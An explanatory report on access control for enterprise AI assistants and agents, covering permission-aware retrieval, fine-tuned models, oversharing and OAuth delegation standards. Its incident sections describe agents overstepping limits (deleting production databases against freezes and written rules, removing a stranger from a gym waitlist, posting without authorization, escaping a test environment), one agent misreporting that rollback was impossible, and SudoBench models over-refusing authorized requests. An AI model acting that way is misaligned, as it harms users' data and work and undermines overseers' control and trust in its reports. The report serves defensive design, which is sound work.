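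The other option is to query the file store live instead of keeping a copy, so that the store checks permissions at each request. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* recommends this. It reports Microsoft's May 2026 tests of four assistants on SharePoint files: its own Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. None opened a file the user had no permission to read, although ChatGPT and Gemini could rely on permissions from their last synchronisation. Claude did worse on a site that an administrator had restricted to certain groups. It told a user outside those groups that a file there existed and summarised it from search metadata.

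Microsoft stands to gain from these results, and one of its complaints is weak. It criticises all three rivals for processing files that a data-loss rule should have blocked, but the testers had configured that rule to block Copilot.

Caches can leak in a similar way. Many systems save an answer and reuse it when the same question comes up again. Suppose the finance director asks how the third quarter went, and the assistant saves the answer under only the text of the question. When the warehouse manager asks the same thing, he gets the director's answer without any search or permission check. Saltzer and Schroeder's distrust of remembered checks applies here, since the system reuses the result of somebody else's check. The cache has to take account of who is asking. Microsoft also recommends checking access again for cached items and deleting them quickly when somebody loses access.

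Shared memory is harder because the assistant writes new text. It might learn from a confidential plan that a depot will close in March, then note this in a team's memory. The note has no access-control list of its own. A cautious designer would show it only to people who may read every source behind it.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule for assistants that several people use together. Everyone involved in an interaction must have access to all the content that goes into the answer. When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, it may use only files that both of them can read. This prevents accidental disclosure as well as theft through instructions hidden in Bob's email. It also makes the assistant less useful, because people often write emails to share facts that the recipient can't look up,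 and Alice would have to add those by hand.

### Why trained weights have no access-control list

Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their subject and style. If those documents include confidential pay policies, the model may reveal them to an employee outside the personnel department. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a paraphrase discloses the same information as a word-for-word copy.

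Retrieval software can skip files that an employee may not see, but no one can do the same with a document the model learned in training. Training adjusts the same weights a little for each passage, so no separate part of the model contains, say, the pay policy. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from shared general abilities without degrading the model.

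A filter on the model's answers can look for card numbers, but it cannot tell whether an answer came from a document that the employee asking may not read. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model. But a company's plans may be spread over hundreds of related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting a group that large would make the model useless.

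They conclude that a company should give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training data. Suppose all 1,000 employees may read 2,000 documents, and 40 engineers may read another 10,000. The company can train a model for everyone on the 2,000 documents or a model for the engineers on all 12,000.

The aim is to find a set of people and a set of documents such that every person may read every document, with as many permitted pairs as possible. With thousands of different access lists, no known method does this quickly in all cases. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut: they take each distinct access list in turn, collect all the documents open to everybody on it, and then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning. The rule ensures that, at the time of training, everyone given the model may read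 every document it was trained on. But permissions change later, and an employee who loses access to one of the documents should also lose access to the model, unless the company retrains it.

A company can apply the same logic by training a separate model for each level of clearance, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a shared model, make this cheaper. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposed models that apply the company's divisions between sets of data to their answers. The LOCKET system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) unlocks adapters with keys. In tests on data that included Enron emails and Yelp reviews, the model stayed about as useful as an unprotected one when the key was valid, and leaked much less personal information when the key was missing or wrong. LOCKET controls which adapter answers but not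 what that adapter has learned, so someone with a stolen key can still reach everything the adapter has learned. An employee with access to several departments may also need a combination of adapters.

### Teaching the model to refuse

A company could instead keep everything in one model and train it to refuse requests based on the asker's role. Ordinary fine-tuning does not achieve this. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to check authorization, reports tests in which conventionally fine-tuned models still gave unauthorized users accurate answers.

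Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested the idea on databases, where a program can determine the right decision exactly. They used two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each database. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth very little. A model had to answer each question with a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse if the role didn't allow that query.

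They compared three designs. In the first, one model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query in a single step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a small model on examples from Spider. They scored refusals with F1, which has a perfect score of 1 and combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused.

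| Design | Spider | BIRD | BIRD, short policies | BIRD, long policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini in one step, with examples | 0.832 | 0.780 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a second model checking | 0.877 | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.933 | 0.663 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The fine-tuned model was the best on data like its training data and the worst on new databases. On BIRD, it let through 19% of the forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were mistakes. The separate checker did better, but it too became much less reliable as policies grew longer, and real company policies are often long.

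These are old and mostly small models, and newer ones would probably score higher. Even then, a company wouldn't need a model to guess what a role may see. Klisura and colleagues determined the correct answers with a conventional program that compares the tables and columns a question needs with the role's permissions. A company can run such a program, or its database's own permission system, in front of the data.

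The same objection applies to *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to enforce roles on documents and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data. At that rate, a company that makes 1,000 access decisions a day would get 150 wrong.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in April and May 2026. The models worked as agents in a fictional consulting firm where, for example, only the head of strategy may see personnel files. The test has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact differs, such as the user's permissions, so that the model should act in one and refuse in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

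Without information about permissions or sources, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs. This is a poor measure of their judgement, because they had no way to tell the two halves of a pair apart and could pass only by chance. With a list of the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, they passed 49%, but they still failed 37% of the authorized requests. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive, even though the user was entitled to it.

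Siu and colleagues then calculated that the pass rate would rise only to 63% if software blocked every unauthorized action, because such software cannot make an overcautious model carry out authorized ones. SudoBench measures actions such as sending files, so its percentages do not apply directly to an assistant that only answers questions. But they suggest that a company should enforce permissions outside the model and also tell the model what the asker may see.

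### Oversharing

An assistant can apply every permission correctly and still show people things that nobody meant them to see. Suppose a manager shared a salary spreadsheet with one colleague through a link open to the whole company, because that was the quickest way to send it. Nobody else knew where the file was. Years later, an employee asks the assistant what department heads earn, and it finds the spreadsheet. The filter lets the file through because the employee has permission to read it.

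This is known as oversharing. Copilot searches an organisation-wide index by meaning as well as by exact words, and Microsoft says it shows users only results they already have access to. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* therefore attributes oversharing to poor data management. That is fair about the cause, but the assistant still raises the risk, because the company had been relying on the file being hard to find and lost that protection when it switched the assistant on.

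Nobody can correct years of permissions by hand before a launch. Petri advises companies to first block the assistant from obviously risky areas, then use scanning tools to find the less obvious ones. One SharePoint setting hides a site's files from searches by people who haven't used them recently. In Microsoft's tests in May, none of the four assistants could find such files. The setting doesn't change permissions, so an employee who has the link can still open the spreadsheet.

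### The claim that 96% of permissions go unused

A widely quoted figure for excess access comes from two security companies, Oso and Cyera. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions and finds that workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. Oso counts a permission as the ability to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource. If the finance employee opened just one of her 12,000 invoices, her permission to read invoices would count as used, so the 96% is not a share of files. The report's finding that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach is more relevant to oversharing.

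Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains the figure differently. It says that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers do anything over 90 days, and that those who do use 17% of their permissions. Oso reports the same figures, but they do not easily produce the 96% in the title. If everyone held equally many permissions, 4% of workers using 17% of theirs would use about 0.7% of all permissions, not 4%. The figures are consistent if the active workers hold nearly a quarter of all permissions, or if the averages cover different applications. Cyera also writes that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data and that 31% can modify or delete it, which cannot both be true. Oso's 31% refers to sensitive data, a broader category.

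Both companies profit from alarm about the result, since Oso sells software that reduces agents' permissions and Cyera sells software that controls which data AI can reach. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, the author says he had wanted for years to show customers how excessive their permissions were. The sample consists of companies that already buy such tools. In *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, says the average company is "almost certainly worse". He may be right, but companies with unusually messy permissions have more reason to become customers.

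The finding that people use little of their access is believable, but Cyera goes too far when it says that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. An accountant may need some permissions only for the annual accounts, and an engineer may need others only in an emergency, so 90 days is too short to tell whether a permission is needed. The study also measured what people did, so the companies' warning that agents will use all the dormant permissions is a prediction.

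### Rules for staff

Companies also restrict what employees may do with AI, regardless of which files they can read. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes custom roles and group permissions that let administrators decide who may connect which applications. For example, a company could let only its finance team connect the invoice store. Administrators of Microsoft's Copilot can choose which agents to allow and search employees' prompts and the answers, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

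Limits on uploading are harder to enforce. Microsoft's data-loss rules can block an answer or a web search when a prompt contains specified kinds of sensitive information, such as card numbers. They are less suited to a confidential strategy memo, which may contain nothing that matches a pattern. An employee can also paste the memo into a personal account with another provider, where the company's rules do not apply. Companies therefore usually keep a list of approved services and block others on work devices. For approved services, Microsoft recommends controlling which sites a connector can reach and whether the provider may store the retrieved data.

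Add-ins need the same attention as websites. Microsoft's testers opened an Excel file whose label forbade extracting its contents. Copilot did not process the file, but the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel read and summarised it.

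## What harm has come from agents with too much access?

A company assistant with too much access can show somebody the wrong file, and an agent can also delete the file or change a record that belongs to someone else. By late 2026 a number of such incidents were public. Some agents made mistakes with permissions they should not have held. In one large case thieves stole an agent's credentials, and the agent did nothing wrong. Other agents pursued a goal by means that nobody had approved. Prompt injection is another possible cause, as in EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot, but it does not appear as a cause in the published accounts of these incidents.

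### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. The app and its database ran on Replit, and he had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company interview that *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent was supposed to change nothing, but it ran commands that wiped the live database. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

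The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The lasting damage was small, but it would have been large if Lemkin had believed the agent.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". Production is the live system, and development is where programmers try things out. If the agent had worked on a separate development database and held no credential for the live one, it could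 have made the same mistake without touching Lemkin's records.

A similar error did more damage in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. Its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* reports that the agent used an access token created for an unrelated job, managing web domains. The token also let it delete production data, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. One command destroyed the live database and all its volume-level backups.

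OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers. The company got its data back only because Railway kept further backups that customers could not see or delete, according to SecurityV0 (2026). A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the deletion. Backups that the token could not access would have let PocketOS restore the database without depending on Railway's private copies.

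PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, which Security Buzz's *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It* says prohibited destructive, irreversible actions without the user's authorization. The agent broke them, as Replit's agent had broken Lemkin's freeze, and afterwards wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Replit's agent had also written a confession, and Tom's Hardware quotes its statement that it had "panicked". Such confessions spread widely, but they are weak evidence about causes. A model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible apology by comparing its instructions with the log of its actions, and "panicked" may not describe anything that happened inside it.

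Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's database after confusing a production environment with a test environment, according to *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), whose title quotes the agent's admission of blame. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted rights, which Replit's customers could have drawn a year earlier.

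An agent can also cause trouble with very little access of its own. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the company forum without authorization. Another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff without the right permissions could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data, The Decoder reports. Meta said nobody had misused user data. If the agent had not had permission to post, its answer would have gone only to the engineer who asked, who might have spotted the error. Restricting the agent's access to the sensitive systems would not have helped, because the employee who made the change had proper access.

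### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft, a sales software company, runs a chat agent called Drift that many businesses put on their websites. Those businesses had connected Drift to other services, mainly Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one application access another with a token instead of the user's password, so Salesloft held tokens that gave access to many companies' data.

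Salesloft confirmed that intruders accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The intruders used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce from 8 to 18 August. CPO Magazine reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected. Because the tokens were valid, the intruders didn't have to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce.

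ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the thieves exported records of support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, and sought further credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A company that had connected Drift, a website chat tool, could therefore have to replace the keys to its cloud servers. The thieves also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection.

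Salesloft told customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but its alert did not say that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google made the theft public six days later. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked tokens, and Wiz advised customers to replace every credential for every application connected to Drift, but these steps could not undo the theft of the records already copied.

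Giving the access tokens a shorter life would have helped little, because the thieves also stole refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. It would have been more effective for Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, much as OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Narrower permissions would also have limited the loss, because a chat tool that records sales enquiries has little need to export a company's whole history of support cases.

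This may not count as an AI incident, since any sales tool with the same connections would have been as valuable to a thief. But agents are useful largely because people connect them to many services, and each connection adds another credential to steal. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers are now also stealing tokens for AI services for "LLM-jacking", which means running models on somebody else's account.

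### Goals pursued by unapproved means

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a man called Andrew who had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Claude as its model. It found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Later, when Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the first person on the list as a test, and that he was now third. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes the case in detail.

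Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, and when Andrew told it to undo the change, it could not. The gym's booking software checked that users were acting for themselves when they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. Nobody appears to have told the stranger, who would have had to rejoin at the end of the list. Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the software company.

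The case is a small example of the difference between permissions and authority. Andrew's permissions covered his own bookings, but the missing check gave his agent the authority to cancel anyone's. Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation would have prevented this, because the booking software would have checked every cancellation as well as every reservation. Andrew could also have prevented it, even without knowing about the flaw, by giving the agent a tool that could only book classes and join waiting lists.

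The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, responded the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) connects the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved.

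A more serious case followed at WorkOS, a company that sells login and access-control software. Somebody gained unauthorized access to one of its internal tools, and Arghire's headline listed the company among the victims of hacks. In its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS traced the access to a security researcher "whose AI agent escaped its testing environment". The researcher's test environment must have failed to contain the agent, and WorkOS's tool must have failed to keep it out. The second failure is more worrying for other companies, because they can't control how carefully strangers isolate their agents.

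In safety tests during 2026, agents also acted outside their tasks or got past their isolation. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes one set of tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately disabled some safeguards and then found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs.

### Was the agent or the configuration at fault?

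Amazon has argued most firmly that the configuration was to blame for its outage. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The interruption lasted about 13 hours, according to AI Incident Database's *Kiro*. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. The newspaper's sources said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but did not need the approval usually required for changes made by humans, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

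Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false".

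Amazon is right that a badly configured role is dangerous whoever uses it. But in saying "not AI", Amazon treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive when both can be true. The role had to permit the change, and something had to choose to make it. Amazon doesn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. It does say that it now requires peer review for production access, which is close to the approval step that the newspaper's sources said was missing.

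Whether a role is "misconfigured" depends partly on how its user behaves, so Amazon cannot settle the question by pointing to the role alone. A role that lets an engineer delete a production environment may cause no trouble for years, because engineers rarely choose to fix a problem by deleting the environment. If the company gives the same role to an agent that does choose that fix, the role turns out to be too broad.

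People have made both arguments about PocketOS too. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) blames human design choices, such as excessive access and fragile backups, that let a trusted system do catastrophic damage. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told Security Buzz that such incidents were a breakdown in "effective, enforceable guardrails" rather than in access control. She is partly right, because every check at Railway worked as configured. But an enforceable limit on what a token may delete is access control, and that limit was missing.

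In the gym case, the security researcher Florian Roth put more of the blame on the user, arguing that Andrew had asked for first place on the list when no legitimate feature could provide it. That objection would be strong if Andrew had asked first, but the ABC reports that the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place. Others blamed the gym's software. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable, so the candidates are the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the faulty system. Australian law has not settled how to choose between them.

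Configuration deserves most of the attention in preventing the next incident. PocketOS could have replaced its token with a more limited one in minutes, and the limit would have worked whatever the model decided. Nobody can remove bad judgement from a model that quickly. The agent's judgement matters more when a company first decides how much access to grant, and the record of agents deleting databases against written instructions is a reason to grant less.

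### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

Early reports can get the cause of an incident wrong. In October 2026, news spread that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denied that a rogue agent had deleted the edited footage. According to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and had to postpone the show until 2027 for a complete re-edit. TV4, like Amazon, has a reputation to protect, but the story had spread internationally before anyone established that an agent was involved.

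The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Lemkin and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described their own losses on social media, while the Kiro and Meta cases became public through the press. A company that restores a database from backup the same afternoon has little reason to tell anyone. But an agent that apologises after severely damaging a business makes a good story, so the press may repeat one such case dozens of times.

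Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, but the larger problem is that the collection doesn't include the total number of tasks agents carried out, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the agents had carried out a million tasks, and one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. The collection also leaves out unreported failures and thefts such as the one at Salesloft.

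For the same reason, the well-known cases include more deletions than credential thefts, but this doesn't show that agent error is more common, and the one theft at Salesloft affected up to 700 companies. The cases also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace. Engineers delete production databases too, and a fair comparison would need the number of mistakes that people and agents make on similar tasks with similar permissions.

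## Under whose identity should an agent act?

A company can compare agents' mistakes with people's only if it knows who made each one, and its logs may not record this. When an agent opens an invoice for a finance employee, the invoice service records the account that the agent used. That could be the employee's own account, a service account shared by several agents, or the agent's own identity, which lets it act on her behalf. The choice also affects how much a thief can take and how much the company has to shut down to stop the theft.

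| Arrangement | What the logs show | What a thief gains | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | the employee | everything she can reach | her login, which locks her out too |
| A shared service account | the account, but neither the agent nor the employee | everything that any agent on the account can reach | the account, which stops all its agents |
| The agent's own identity, on her behalf | the agent and the employee | what the stolen token permits, until it expires | this agent, or this one grant |

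### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

An agent can borrow the employee's login if she gives it her password, if it uses a browser in which she is already logged in, or if it runs on her laptop under her account. Borrowing a login takes almost no preparation and works even with services that don't support agents. But the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls such sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Its members reported that assistants at private equity firms searched SharePoint and email under partners' credentials while examining possible mergers, and that insurers' agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

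These are anecdotes, and the foundation promotes standards that would replace the practice. But the problem with the logs is real. If a competitor obtains the invoices, the invoice service's log records only that the finance employee opened them. An investigator might learn of the agent's role from other records, if anyone kept them. Software that detects stolen accounts also becomes less reliable, because it is designed for accounts that each behave like one person. Reading thousands of invoices in an hour would be a warning sign in an employee but may be normal for her agent.

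If an agent uses a shared service account, it doesn't need an employee's login, but the log no longer shows whom the agent was working for. The account also needs enough permissions for every task that any of its agents performs. An agent on such an account can easily become a confused deputy, using its permissions to do something for an employee that the employee isn't allowed to do. Microsoft warns that sharing a secret between agents makes revocation slow and incomplete. Somebody has to find every agent that uses the secret and give it a new one.

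Some agents have no user, though. A nightly job that lists overdue invoices runs on behalf of the finance department rather than any one person in it. A service account that can only read invoices suits this job well, as long as no other agent is given the same key.

Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the logs exist, because nobody settled whether the agent was acting as itself, for a user, or as some mix of the two. It recommends that each log entry record the agent, its role and effective permissions, the resource, the action and any user it was acting for. The entry should also include an identifier that links it to entries from the same task in other systems.

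### Credentials that last too long

NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to correct. These include sharing credentials and giving agents API keys or tokens that remain valid for a long time. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

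Members of the OpenID Foundation's group saw tokens with four-month lifetimes in production systems. The foundation thinks most tokens for agents should expire within minutes. A thief who steals a four-month token on its first day can use it about 35,000 times as long as a five-minute token.

NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access, even if its own permissions are narrow. The PocketOS agent did something similar with the token for managing web domains. Giving that agent its own identity would not have helped while it could still reach that token, so a company has to clean up old credentials as well as issue new ones.

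Replacing old keys with modern tokens does not automatically narrow access either, because, as NIST notes, a company can put broad permissions in a well-designed token. Some services also leave customers little choice but to use keys. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation complained that direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys. Anthropic plans to phase out such keys for Defense Access, but this covers only one group of customers.

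NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This is easier inside a company than for consumers, because an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from her agent if the agent logs in with her password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

A company that requires a lot of paperwork for every agent may end up with more agents using borrowed logins. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they get days, rather than months, to connect agents to company systems, and many fall back on existing keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a burdensome registration process drives employees to create agents in secret.

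### A delegation, step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two easily confused ways for an agent to act for a user. In impersonation, the service cannot tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the service can see that it represents the user. Impersonation does not require a password. For example, a company could give the agent a token that names only the employee and expires after ten minutes. The short lifetime would limit what a thief could do with the token, but the log would still record the agent's actions as the employee's.

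Delegation usually starts with OAuth, the standard that Salesloft's customers used to connect Drift. An authorization server, often part of the company's login system, issues the tokens. Each token has a scope, a short list of the kinds of operation it permits. For the invoice task, the process could run as follows:

1. The agent's software contacts the invoice service without a token. The service refuses, states which scope it requires and indicates where to find the authorization server.
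2. The software opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. Its request names the invoice service and the scope, and includes a scrambled version of a secret that the software has just generated.
3. The employee logs in and agrees. She enters her password on the company's own page, so the agent never receives it.
4. The server returns a one-time code through the browser. The software sends back the code with the original secret and receives an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.
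5. The software exchanges this token for one that also names the agent. It sends the employee's token, a credential that identifies the agent, and the service and scope it wants. The server checks both credentials and whether this agent may act for this employee.
6. The software presents the new token with every request. The invoice service checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry before it answers.

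The fifth step is needed because the first token identifies only the application that requested it. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that one registered application can run many agents, so an entry for "the company's agent platform" would not show which agent opened the invoices.

Suppose the invoice agent receives its token at 10:00, finds the 40 overdue invoices, and asks a second agent to add up the amounts. The second agent does not need to search, so at 10:01 the software performs another exchange and gets it a narrower token. The two tokens might contain the following:

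| Field | Invoice agent's token | Adding agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | finance employee | finance employee |
| Acting agent (`act`) | invoice agent | adding agent, with the invoice agent nested inside as the earlier actor |
| Audience (`aud`) | invoice service | invoice service |
| Scope (`scope`) | invoices.search, invoices.read | invoices.read |
| Detailed limits (`authorization_details`) | invoices more than 60 days overdue | the 40 invoices found |
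| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 | 10:02 |

The audience is the service that should accept the token, so the mail service would reject both of these tokens. The authorization server signs each token, so changing a field would make the signature invalid. Someone who stole the adding agent's token could read 40 invoices for up to a minute, while someone with the employee's login could read all 12,000.

The exchange has weaknesses. Jones and colleagues allow the new token to be narrower than the old one but do not require it, so the narrowing depends on the company's policy at the authorization server. They also say that a service must consider only the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request, and that earlier actors are listed only for information. If an untrusted outside agent had passed the job along, the invoice service could record the agent's name but would not refuse the request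 for that reason. The company would have to block that agent at the authorization server.

Cancelling a token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. If the company revoked the invoice agent's token at 10:01:30, the adding agent could continue using its own token for another 30 seconds. That delay is tolerable when tokens last one minute, but not when they last four months, unless services check for revoked tokens at each request.

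OAuth also assumes that one user has granted the access. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent serving a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions, and finds no standard way to express whose permissions should apply. Bhatt and colleagues' rule for shared assistants would let the agent read only what every member may read. That is safe, but a single new member with little access could make the agent nearly useless.

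### What the other standards add

Token exchange does not solve several problems, including how to prove which software is running and how to stop a thief from using a token. Other standards address some of these problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has finished some of those standards and is still drafting others.

| Standard | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
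|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | tokens that name user and agent | finished |
| SPIFFE | identity for running software | published and available |
| WIMSE | identity for software across different systems | IETF drafts |
| DPoP | protection against stolen tokens | finished |
| Rich Authorization Requests | detailed limits | finished |
| Transaction Tokens | the same context throughout a chain of calls | IETF draft, near the end of the working group's process |
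| Identity Assertion grant | access that the company's login system manages | IETF draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile | consistent naming of agents | draft by one author |
| MCP authorization | OAuth rules for agents' tools | published July 2026, partly based on drafts |

**SPIFFE and WIMSE.** If the credential that identifies the agent in the fifth step above were a permanent key in a file, the whole arrangement would depend on the kind of secret NIST warns about. SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, an identity that other programs can verify cryptographically without relying on a permanent secret. In a typical deployment, the machine or platform that runs the program confirms which program it is, and the program receives a short-lived certificate. This certificate proves only which software is running, so the agent still needs the employee's grant to read invoices.

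WIMSE is meant to carry this kind of identity between systems. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes how workloads can pass identity and security information to one another. The credential format in *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft as of its 30 October update. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes using WIMSE and OAuth for agents instead of inventing new protocols. That seems sensible, because services already support OAuth and have little reason to adopt a separate login system for agents.

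Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) turns a bearer token into one that only its owner can use. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the software signs a fresh proof with the private key for every request. A service that enforces DPoP rejects a copied token if it arrives without a valid proof.

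DPoP could have made the stolen Drift tokens useless unless the thieves had also obtained the private keys. That was a real possibility, since the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform for months. The OpenID Foundation recommends keeping agents' secrets in protected hardware, where a thief cannot easily copy them, but someone who controls the agent's machine may still be able to use the key without copying it.

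A scope such as invoices.read covers every invoice. **Rich Authorization Requests** let the software send a structured description of the access it needs instead, which could list 40 invoice numbers or set a maximum payment. The "detailed limits" in the tokens above are of this kind. They work only if the invoice service supports them, and someone still has to work out what the task requires.

The invoice service may call a customer database and a document store before it can answer, and those systems need a record of why the request reached them. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the first service exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token that records the user or workload, the permitted purpose and chosen details of the original request. Each later service checks this token and passes it on.

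An attacker who takes over the document store therefore cannot easily invent a request or change the name of the user. The tokens should last minutes at most, and they work within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. In the basic design, every service in the chain gets the same token, which keeps access from expanding along the chain but does not narrow it at each step. The draft lets a transaction token outlive the access token behind it if the issuer's policy allows it, so a company that wants quick revocation has to check that policy. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the design to agents without adding a new type of token.

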